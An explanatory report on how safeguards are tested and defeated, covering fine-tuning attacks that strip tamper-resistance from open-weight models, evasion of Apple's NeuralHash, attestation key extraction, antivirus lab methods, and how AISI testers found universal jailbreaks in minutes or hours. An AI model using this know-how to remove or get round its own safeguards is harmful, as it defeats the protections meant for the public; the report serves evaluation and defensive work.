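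Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such filters are worth releasing alongside open models but say users can trivially disable them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise notes that controls on a model's inputs and outputs can't constrain someone who has the weights. A guard model's detection rate is therefore useful to an operator who wants to keep the guard model on, but it is no evidence that releasing an open-weight chatbot with one is safe.

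Developers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the chatbot's own parameters, which the user can't leave out but can still change by training the chatbot further. Researchers measure how long a safeguard lasts by counting the training steps before it fails. In each step, software shows the chatbot a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts its parameters.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two safeguards designed to survive further training. One, RepNoise, is meant to make the model's internal calculations about harmful material look like random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model refused more than 90% of harmful questions even after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test had no random variation and so gave the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues added random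 variation and ran each test five times, the worst runs at two of the settings left the model about as harmful as the original without RepNoise.

The other safeguard was TAR, which trains a model to withstand simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) claims that attackers can't remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of further training. According to Qi and colleagues, the fuller claim was up to 5,000 steps. On a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge, the protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. An attacker needs only one good run, and after 1,000 steps the best of five runs scored above 60% in each of the three setups that Qi and colleagues repeated, close to the original model's score.

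TAR also damaged the model, whose score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74% to 5%. The model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did. Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly what such safeguards withstand, though they don't conclude that the safeguards are worthless. They give the example of burglar-resistant safes, for which a TL-15 rating means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

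### Safeguards that fail after more training

Developers of newer safeguards have mostly tested them against a fixed amount of training, although the attacker decides when to stop. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six of these safeguards to four models and trained each combination at three learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the model. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps. Software scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness.

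All 72 models ended more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.37. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for an unprotected model. Other combinations gave quite different results at the highest learning rate, as shown here. Capability is the average share of general multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly.

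| Safeguard and model | Harmfulness after training | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.39 | 45% | 54% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.24 | 46% | 26% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.07 | 43% | 38% |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, he damaged the model so badly that it would probably be of little use to him. The only real success was VAA on Zephyr, but the safeguard itself lowered Zephyr's score, which was 66% without it. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once at each learning rate and used a single set of harmful examples. They also don't know whether VAA would have held out beyond 3,375 steps.

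*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the most damaging of nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra safeguards. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Under its most damaging attack, every model scored at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale. The safeguard TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it had also reduced the model's knowledge score from 0.45 to about 0.18 before any attack.

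Some safeguards did better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested a version limited to 64 training steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the examples. A safeguard called Booster, tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster could help a business avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident when it trains the model on its own documents, but it is little help against someone who wants to remove the safeguards and can choose the training examples.

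For safeguards that developers add after a model has acquired its knowledge, Casper and colleagues put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps, although developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start has worked better.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran their detector on the training data, before any customer had the model, to remove biology texts that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those it labelled harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data.

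The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Ten thousand steps may still be cheap for an attacker. The researchers' runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 if each processor rented for $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know whether finding suitable training text would be a serious obstacle. It might be for someone who knows little biology, but researchers could request the dataset used in this experiment.

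A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied scientific abstracts containing the answers, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also trained the model further. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood both attacks together. Someone who already has the right papers needs the model less, but the model might still save them a lot of reading.

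Researchers also disagree about why filtering works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the attacker's need to reteach everything the filter removed can't be the whole explanation, because how fast a model learns also depends on how its parameters are arranged. The paper describes a change that makes an unfiltered model slower to recover the knowledge than a filtered one, without removing any data or changing the model's answers. If that is right, the 10,000-step figure measures resistance to one way of training, and another way might need far fewer steps.

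*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but the experiments stopped at about 7 billion parameters. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slipped through. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity, and its value against hacking is uncertain because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

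Counting training steps also misses part of the risk, because people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious retraining before release.

### Scanning pictures on the phone

A company that scans pictures on customers' phones can compare them with a list of known illegal pictures. An exact hash would miss a copy saved at a slightly different size, so the company can use a perceptual hash, which is a short code computed from what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, which might give 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy produces almost the same sequence, and the software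 reports a match if the two sequences differ in fewer than a set number of places.

In August 2021, Apple proposed using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to find known pictures of child sexual abuse. The phone would check pictures before uploading them to iCloud Photos. Apple would learn about matches only after an account had roughly 30, and an employee would then review them. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

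Apple's design hid the result of each comparison from the phone's owner. This removed one of the advantages a customer usually has when screening runs locally, but the software that computed the hashes still had to be on the phone. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating system, and others soon produced unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't final and that a second hash on its servers would catch false matches. A customer could also avoid the scan by not using iCloud Photos.

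Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after privacy advocates and security researchers strongly criticized it, and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. Its stated reasons concerned privacy and security, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that people could have evaded the scan.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain et al., 2022) provides better evidence, from tests of several common perceptual hashes. The attack altered more than 99.9% of the pictures enough to prevent a match while keeping their content recognisable. The attacker only had to be able to compute the hash, not know how it worked, and that ability is hard to deny someone who has the software on his own phone.

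A looser threshold would make the attack harder, but it would also match more unrelated pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated that a threshold loose enough to help would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day on a large messaging service. If a million of those were illegal, 999 out of every 1,000 alarms would be false, and someone would have to look at a very large number of innocent people's private pictures to find the illegal ones.

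These results apply to people who deliberately alter their pictures. A scan could still catch people who share known pictures unchanged, and the experiment can't show how many people would alter theirs.

### What the price of a cheat measures

Players of many online games must install anti-cheat software, which looks for programs that give them an unfair advantage, such as automatic aiming. It often runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A player owns the computer and can delete the software, but the game's servers will then block him from playing, so a cheater has to leave the detector running and evade it. This gives the game company much more control than the developer of a guard model has.

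A player can also pay someone else to get around a game's cheat detection. Many sellers offer cheats by subscription and update them when the game company finds a way to detect them. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins et al., 2024) compared games by what their cheats cost and how often the cheats stopped working. By these measures, Valorant and Fortnite were among the best protected, while Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 did badly. Cheats generally cost more for games with stronger technical defences.

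The price of cheats has an advantage over the usual detection rate as a measure of how well a detector works. A laboratory test may use a weak attack, but cheat sellers earn money only if their product works against the current version of the detector. They have every reason to look for the cheapest method, and they keep looking after each update. A high price that lasts for months is therefore decent evidence that a game is hard to cheat in.

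The comparison also has to account for reliability. If two cheats each cost $60 a month, but one works for all 30 days and the other for 15, the buyer pays $2 per usable day for the first and $4 for the second. If the second also gets his account banned, he has to pay for a new account and perhaps another copy of the game.

But price also depends on the number of buyers. Suppose two games are equally hard to cheat in, and keeping a cheat working in either one costs its seller $20,000 a month. A seller with 1,000 cheat subscribers can cover this by charging $20 each, while one with 100 has to charge $200. Judged by price, the second game would look ten times better protected than the first. Competition between sellers, the wealth of a game's players and fraud also affect prices. Sellers may exaggerate how reliable their products are, and people who write cheats for themselves or a few friends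 never advertise a price.

Comparisons over time within a single game are probably more trustworthy than comparisons between games, because the players and sellers change less. If the price of cheats doubles and they fail more often just after an anti-cheat update, the update is a likely cause. Even then, the price measures how hard it is to cheat and doesn't show how many players do it.

### Proving what software is running

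A company could try to make sure that a detector on a customer's machine is present and unmodified before providing a service. Hardware attestation is the usual proposal, and in its common form it works like this:

1. As the computer starts, it computes a hash of each important piece of software before running it, and a security chip records the hashes.
2. The company's server sends a fresh random number, so that an old recording won't work as an answer.
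3. The chip signs the number and its record with a secret key that the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read.
4. The server checks the signature, compares the hashes with an approved list, and refuses service if they don't match.

Game companies already use some of this technology. On Windows 11, Valorant requires a security chip and Secure Boot, which stops the computer from starting with unapproved system software. Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for the public test of Battlefield 6 in August 2025, but cheaters appeared within days. The company said it had never expected Secure Boot to stop all cheating.

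Attestation proves which software a computer loaded, but approved software can still have flaws that an attacker exploits after it starts. Some video game cheaters use a second computer, connected through special hardware, to read the game's memory. The gaming computer may pass every software check because the cheat isn't running on it. Attestation may still be worth having, because the extra equipment makes cheating more expensive.

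The signing key is another weakness, because the customer has the chip and can spend as much time on it as he wants. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, which let them forge the proof that software was running in a protected area. Intel issued fixes. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a physical attack that recovered such keys from newer server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. These attacks took skilled researchers, and they targeted protected areas inside processors rather than the startup checks that games use. But a stolen key can be useful to people who couldn't extract one themselves, at least until the manufacturer revokes it.

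Attestation also works only if someone can refuse service. A game company can refuse because players need its servers, but users can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues discuss locking a model to certified hardware so that it won't run anywhere else, but note that it would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. They expect the need for specialised, secure hardware to be a significant barrier, and think the approach could at best improve safety in niche applications.

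## Independent tests of antivirus and EDR products

Most buyers of security software can't run their own experiments, so they rely on the scores that testing laboratories publish. The laboratories test whole products, usually with the latest updates and a connection to the vendor's servers, so their tests are more realistic than many academic experiments. But to compare products fairly, a laboratory has to use the same attacks on all of them, whereas a malware author with a licence prepares his attack for one product.

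### How the main tests work

The German company AV-TEST uses very recent malware. According to its *Test Modules under Windows*, testers open infected websites and emails, using only malware the company discovered in the past 24 hours, and check whether the product stops the attack completely, partly or not at all. The product also scans a collection of widespread malware from the previous four weeks, and the testers run whatever the scan missed. The product has internet access throughout. In one round, AV-TEST (2025) used 401 samples for the website and email test and 15,629 for the collection.

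AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* also describes how the company counts false alarms. With each product running, testers visit several hundred popular websites, scan hundreds of thousands of harmless files and install common programs. AV-TEST excludes doubtful files, such as remote administration software and password recovery programs. This makes the count cleaner, but intruders use such tools too, so the test can't measure how well a product distinguishes an intruder from a company's own IT staff.

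AV-TEST gives products up to six points each for protection, performance (how little they slow the computer) and usability, which covers false alarms. In July and August 2026, all 16 products in AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirussoftware for business users* (2026) earned all six points for protection, so a buyer can't use that score to choose between them. AV-TEST doesn't say in its FAQ who pays for these comparisons, but it lets manufacturers use its certificates in their marketing for 12 months.

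AV-Comparatives, an Austrian organisation, finds malicious web addresses with its own crawler and by hand. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* sets out the procedure for each case:

1. The testers update every product and check that its cloud connection works.
2. Software opens the same malicious address on all the test machines at once.
3. If a product asks the user what to do, the testers always choose "allow".
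4. They wait several minutes, so that the malware can act and the product can still react.
5. Separate monitoring software checks whether the malware changed the system, and the machine returns to its original state.

AV-Comparatives gives a product full credit if it protects the system by any means, and half credit if the system is compromised only because the user clicked "allow". To count false alarms, the testers visit about 1,000 popular domains and install about 100 popular programs. In the consumer series, a product with too many false alarms gets a lower award, according to the *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

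Since the start of 2026, the consumer test has used exactly 100 cases a month. The testers begin with slightly more and drop cases that every product detected, oldest first, according to AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026). This keeps the set fresh, but the choice of cases then depends partly on the results. If a product misses 2 of 110 cases and the testers drop 10 that every product detected, its score falls from 98.2% to 98%.

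Vendors enter the public series for free. AV-Comparatives' *Funding* lists money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and universities, along with fees from vendors who want advice after a test or the right to use its logos. These fees can also cover lists of samples and details of false alarms, according to AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure*. A vendor can use this information to fix real weaknesses, though it learns most about the kinds of malware that the laboratory collects.

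SE Labs, a British company, tests internet-connected products against live threats from websites and email and against targeted attacks. It uses the same targeted attacks on every product and says in AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) that they use "well established techniques". (AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is an industry body that includes both vendors and testers.) SE Labs gives each product a protection rating and a "legitimacy" rating for how it treats harmless software, then combines the two into a total accuracy rating. In the home-user results for late 2025, listed among SE Labs' *All Press Releases*, six products scored 100% for both protection and legitimacy, and four others also received the top award, AAA.

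SE Labs doesn't let a vendor sponsor a comparison with its competitors, but vendors do pay for reports on single products. Under SE Labs' rules, they can decide whether to publish these reports after seeing the results. If ten vendors each commissioned one and four did badly, readers might see only the six good reports. For comparative reports, vendors have to commit before the test starts. SE Labs says most of its testing is private.

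MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which mainly test EDR products and are named after its catalogue of attackers' techniques. The evaluators reproduce the methods of known hacking groups step by step rather than collecting fresh malware. They do this on a network where the vendors have installed their products, with the vendors' cloud services available. According to SC Media, the groups for 2025 were Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, which works for the Chinese state. The participating vendors pay for the evaluations.

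MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but doesn't rank the products, so readers have to judge which steps matter. Vendors often offer their own interpretation of the results. Palo Alto Networks, for example, advertised that its product had identified 100% of the techniques in two successive rounds. A product that raises alarms constantly can detect everything more easily, and MITRE began recording the volume of alerts in 2024. The head of the programme told CyberScoop that some vendors in that year's round had higher false positive rates than detection rates.

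### One result in full

AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) gives these results for 16 products, each facing the same 200 cases:

| Product | Blocked | Depended on the user | Compromised | Protection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| Elastic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
| Avast, ESET, Norton | 199 | 0 | 1 | 99.5% | 2 |
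| Kaspersky | 199 | 0 | 1 | 99.5% | 3 |
| Microsoft, VIPRE | 198 | 0 | 2 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Cisco | 197 | 0 | 3 | 98.5% | 0 |
| G Data | 197 | 0 | 3 | 98.5% | 1 |
| CrowdStrike | 197 | 0 | 3 | 98.5% | 2 |
| K7 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Sophos | 195 | 2 | 3 | 98.0% | 1 |
| Trellix | 196 | 0 | 4 | 98.0% | 6 |
| ManageEngine | 196 | 0 | 4 | 98.0% | 16 |
| SenseOn | 191 | 0 | 9 | 95.5% | 1 |

Most of the differences in protection are small enough that chance could easily explain them. Bitdefender missed no cases and CrowdStrike missed three. If the two products were equally good, each of those three misses would be equally likely to fall on either one, and all three would fall on the same product a quarter of the time. SenseOn's nine misses against Bitdefender's none are harder to explain by chance, because a split that uneven would occur in only about one in 256 comparisons of equally good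 products. AV-Comparatives groups products into clusters and treats those within a cluster as equally effective, provided that they don't raise too many false alarms.

A product that misses 1% of such malware has about a 13% chance of catching all 200 cases, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a product is perfect either. The order at the top also changed soon afterwards. In AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), which covers 400 cases from March to June, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic all scored 99.8%, or about one miss each. Bitdefender and Elastic therefore each missed something in May or June, while Kaspersky probably missed nothing more.

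A buyer can learn at least as much from the false alarms. Elastic caught two more attacks than Microsoft but raised six false alarms to Microsoft's none. The published method uses about 1,100 harmless items in the false-alarm test. If this test did the same and the differences between the products are real, a company whose computers meet 1,000 new harmless items for every malicious one would get about 545 more false alarms from Elastic for each extra attack it stopped. The 1,000-to-1 ratio is invented, and the two extra misses could be chance, but a company with few security staff might reasonably prefer Microsoft despite its lower detection score.

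The products ranked somewhat differently in a separate test with 1,000 malicious files. K7 caught 96.0%, the lowest rate, although it had matched CrowdStrike on the web test. Elastic caught every file but fell into the "high" band of 31 to 65 false alarms on uncommon and non-business software, while Microsoft had no more than five. None of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business software.

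Some of the 16 products in the table share a detection engine. Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's engine alongside their own protection, and Norton uses Avast's. Testing malware against one product may therefore help its author evade others with the same engine. What the author learns may not work equally well against all of them, because their results differ. Bitdefender missed no cases, while SenseOn missed nine.

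### Testing old versions on new malware

A product with a cloud connection can catch a program because the vendor analysed it an hour earlier. This helps customers but hides how well the product recognises malware that the vendor has never seen, which retrospective tests try to measure. The testers update a product, then freeze it by cutting off updates and its internet connection. They collect malware that first appears over the following days or weeks, scan it with the frozen version, and in some tests run whatever the scan missed.

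AV-Comparatives ran such tests for years and directs readers who care about offline protection to its Heuristic/Behaviour Test. Virus Bulletin, a British magazine and testing organisation, compared how well products detected malware from the weeks before the freeze and from the week after it. A large drop in detection suggested that a product depended on having seen each family before. Pendlebury and colleagues recommended a similar split by date for research classifiers.

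New malware wasn't necessarily designed to evade the product being tested. Suppose the frozen version catches 80 of 100 new programs. Some developers whose programs got through may have tested them against the product, while others were lucky or had tested against a competitor. A developer who tests against the frozen version before releasing anything doesn't face an 80% risk of detection by it, because he releases only the programs it misses.

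In another respect, the test is too harsh on the product, because a victim's copy normally has newer updates and a connection to the vendor. A retrospective score can therefore be too high or too low for a prepared attacker, and correcting it requires knowing how much the attacker tested and how soon they attack.

### Products prepared for the test

Vendors can also tailor their products to the tests. In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products that differed from what most of its customers used. The submitted versions had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. The versions for Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings, which the laboratories said gave considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year. Days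 later they also withdrew that year's awards from Tencent, another Chinese company, whose products contained optimisations that raised scores in speed tests but did little for ordinary users.

Today's business tests let vendors change the settings openly. AV-Comparatives invites every vendor to configure its own product and publishes the changes. It requires the same settings in every test, so that a vendor can't choose maximum protection when testers measure detection and maximum speed when they measure performance. In the 2026 test above, K7 kept its default settings. CrowdStrike set everything to its strictest level, "Extra Aggressive", and Elastic set its malware threshold to "aggressive". Microsoft's product sent all suspicious samples to Microsoft.

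AV-Comparatives tests business products with the vendor's settings because some come with all their protection switched off. The vendor expects an administrator to configure them, so testing them as delivered would be pointless. But the score applies only to customers who use the same settings. AV-Comparatives warns that any setting it lists as enabled may be disabled in the reader's company, and a careless administrator may leave it that way. AV-TEST likewise uses the vendor's settings for business products but the defaults for home products, so home tests probably come closer to what customers actually run.

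### Vendors who leave

Vendors can also decline to take part. MITRE's evaluations had 11 participants in 2025, down from 30 in 2022 according to Techzine Global's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts 19 in 2024 and names Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks as the most notable absences in 2025.

All three withdrew because the evaluations took too many resources, according to SC Media. Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing. Forrester, a market research company, thought some vendors had put their own product work first, probably because of market conditions and investment elsewhere.

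The test had also become harder to do well in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, MITRE's Clancy said the team tries to make each round harder than the last and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right". A product manager at ManageEngine said the counting of alerts was a particular challenge. A vendor that has already advertised a perfect result has little to gain from a harder test, though there is no evidence that this is why Palo Alto Networks withdrew.

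Vendors do a lot of work to prepare for these evaluations, partly because MITRE announces the threats beforehand and lets them adjust their tools during the test. Techzine Global calls it "a kind of open-book test". The results do show which detections needed a configuration change. In an actual intrusion, the defender usually doesn't know who will attack, and the attacker may have studied the product for weeks. MITRE's results are therefore better evidence of what a well-prepared product can detect than of what an ordinary customer would notice.

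MITRE has promised to talk more with vendors for the 2026 round, which may bring some of them back. Field Effect (2026), a smaller security company, announced in May that it would take part.

### Who may test and publish

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without permission. Network Associates, which then owned McAfee, used such a clause against a magazine that had reviewed its firewall in 1999. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the clause. The court objected mainly to deceptive wording that made the ban look like a legal rule, so the decision didn't give reviewers a general right to publish.

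A larger dispute began in February 2017, when the EDR vendor CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, an American testing company. CrowdStrike had earlier hired NSS Labs for private tests. NSS Labs then obtained the product through a reseller for a public comparison, which CrowdStrike said violated its licence terms. A federal judge in Delaware refused CrowdStrike's request to block publication, and NSS Labs published a poor rating. The results were incomplete because CrowdStrike had cut off NSS Labs' access during the test. A vendor can use the same control to disconnect a criminal with a stolen licence.

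CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019. NSS Labs then retracted the result, acknowledging that it was inaccurate and that the testers hadn't properly enabled the product's preventive features. The retraction shows that CrowdStrike had a real complaint about this test, and that a tester working without the vendor's help can get a configuration badly wrong. It leaves open whether a vendor should be able to forbid a test.

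In September 2018, NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It claimed that vendors had used AMTSO to agree on a testing standard and then to boycott laboratories that didn't follow it. The vendors and AMTSO denied this. A settlement ended the case against CrowdStrike. The court dismissed the claims against the others in 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. NSS Labs dropped the case before the end of the year, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS Labs closed in October 2020.

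### What AMTSO's standard requires

The AMTSO standard, adopted in 2018, governs how testers and vendors deal with each other. A tester must notify the vendors and provide a test plan covering what it will test, how, and who is paying. Vendors can comment on the plan and dispute results. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the procedure and publishes its finding.

A vendor can also become a "participant", which guarantees it certain rights in return for attestations, or formal promises about its conduct. Few vendors do so. AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Consumer Test Series 2026* (2026) lists 4 participants and 12 vendors that AV-TEST included without that status, and its *AV-Test Windows Business Test Series 2026* (2026) lists 2 and 12. A laboratory can therefore follow the standard and still test vendors that haven't signed up to it, which weakens the idea that the standard gives vendors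 a veto.

AMTSO's records suggest that vendors may get little advance notice of tests, which they could use to tune their products. AV-TEST issued its notices for both 2026 series on the day testing began. SE Labs' notice for the third quarter is dated a week after testing began.

The standard doesn't set a minimum quality for samples or a pass mark, and it allows vendors to pay for tests. It also doesn't require anyone to adapt an attack to the product. A test could comply while using only malware that every product has been able to detect for months. Compliance is a reason to trust that the tester disclosed its method and treated vendors fairly, but readers still have to judge whether the method answers their question.

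AMTSO's membership is one reason for suspicion, because it includes the companies under test. An interview with AV-TEST's chief technology officer on AMTSO's website also describes him as an AMTSO director. However, the group would know less about how the products work if it included only testers, and it would have much less reason to protect independent testing if it included none.

### Should vendors help the people who test them?

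NSS Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* advised customers to "follow the money." The company said that vendors paid nothing for its group tests, and it advised readers to assume that a vendor had paid for a test if no product failed. AV-TEST's 16 perfect protection scores would be suspect under that rule.

Another explanation is that current products easily catch most common malware. AV-Comparatives says that nearly all the major products deal well with the exploits it finds, and that few exploits work on a fully patched Windows computer, which leaves it little to test with. A test that every product passes may be too easy without being corrupt, but either way it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

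Vendors can help testers by confirming that a product is working, explaining a setting, or showing that a supposedly malicious file was broken or harmless. They can also fix the problems a test reveals. In AV-Comparatives' March test, Trellix had a fault that caused extra misses, which it had fixed by the time the results came out. The other vendors corrected their false alarms promptly. These corrections benefit even customers who never read the report.

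A tester who depends on vendors' fees may avoid tests that would embarrass them. A senior research fellow at the antivirus vendor ESET, writing for SC Media, described the main certification testers as constantly negotiating with vendors "who are their customers", and thought that these checks helped to keep everyone honest. He worked for a vendor, so his view is unsurprising. The Qihoo case gives it some support, since laboratories with commercial ties to vendors did expose one and cancel its awards, but the case doesn't show how often such laboratories miss cheating.

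Vendor cooperation before and after a test seems easier to defend than vendor control over publication. A vendor's help with configuration makes the result more accurate for well-run installations. But if the vendor can also withhold bad results, readers see a biased selection, however carefully the laboratory ran each test.

### What 99% means against a prepared attacker

A product that stops 99% of the cases in such a test won't necessarily stop a prepared attacker 99 times out of 100. A test set may contain a few programs whose authors rehearsed against the product and many whose authors didn't. If s is the share of rehearsed programs, p the detection rate for them and c the detection rate for the rest, then

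score = s × p + (1 − s) × c

Suppose 2 of 200 malware samples had been tested against the product by their authors beforehand. The product scores 99% if it misses only those 2, and also if it catches them but misses 2 others. The score therefore doesn't show how well the product detects malware that was tested against it. The laboratory also doesn't know what share of its samples were tested this way, because malware carries no record of what its author tested it on.

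Fresh samples help a little, because malware that AV-TEST found within 24 hours may include programs that someone checked against a current product the day before. But a laboratory can only use samples it has found, and it looks mostly for malware that ordinary users are likely to encounter. AV-Comparatives says a 100% score means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in that test. A program that an attacker wrote for one company and sent to one employee probably won't reach a laboratory in time to be included in a test.

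Some laboratories also run tests that imitate skilled intruders. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) used 50 targeted attack scenarios and considered how products responded and what a breach might cost. In the 2026 edition, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). These tests are more useful to a company facing targeted attacks than testing another few hundred common downloads would be. But they use a set list of scenarios, so they don't reproduce a prepared attacker who keeps revising the attack.

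The tests are much better evidence about ordinary risks. Most companies encounter a lot of malware that attackers didn't tailor to them, and a product that misses 9 of 200 common threats probably leaves its customers more work than one that misses none. The false-alarm counts are also useful because harmless programs don't adapt to the detector, so a product that flags many of them in the laboratory will probably flag many in an office too.

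Repeated tests can also show when a product has become worse. If it usually misses 2 of 200 cases and suddenly misses 20, and the laboratory hasn't changed its method, something has probably gone wrong with an update. A difference of a few points between years is harder to interpret. For example, AV-Comparatives decided to drop some of the cases that every product catches, which could make a consumer product's 2026 score slightly lower than its 2025 score even if the product was just as good.

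## Independent tests of AI safeguards

Unlike antivirus laboratories, outside testers of AI systems often attack a single system and keep changing their approach until something works. This is much closer to what a hostile customer would do, but the results depend heavily on who the testers are and how long they keep trying.

An outside tester usually faces a provider's refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring all together, and can't always tell which one stopped an attack.

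### What counts as a jailbreak

Some testers record how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and others estimate what an automated search would cost. Both have to decide what counts as success. A trick that gets one forbidden answer may take five minutes to find, so most testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests.

Tests of AI safeguards differ on when a technique counts as universal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) requires the answers to be almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's first bug bounty required participants to get answers to all ten questions, so someone who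 got eight would have failed despite meeting the 75% standard.

Whether a technique that meets the 75% standard is good enough for an attacker depends on how many failures the provider lets him have. In the ten-step example given earlier, an attacker who succeeded 75% of the time would get every answer only about 6% of the time with one attempt at each, but 52% of the time with two.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

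The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker, with the companies' cooperation. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the other's.

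The expert took ten minutes to find and exploit a weakness that was already public, and seven hours to develop a new technique. The fortyfold difference is therefore partly due to the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up. If somebody published the second technique, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, until the provider fixed the problem. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who could copy the expert's work would not need to develop one.

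Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. The same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological requests than for others, because some companies add classifiers for only one domain. Domains with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, since the provider can block more without annoying honest customers. Models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

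More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort the company puts into them. That seems plausible, and it means a buyer can't assume that a provider's newest and most capable model is also its best protected.

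AISI didn't name the two models because it wanted to show general trends rather than compare companies, so a buyer can't learn much else from these results either.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published the first edition of a leaderboard that names the four models it covers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

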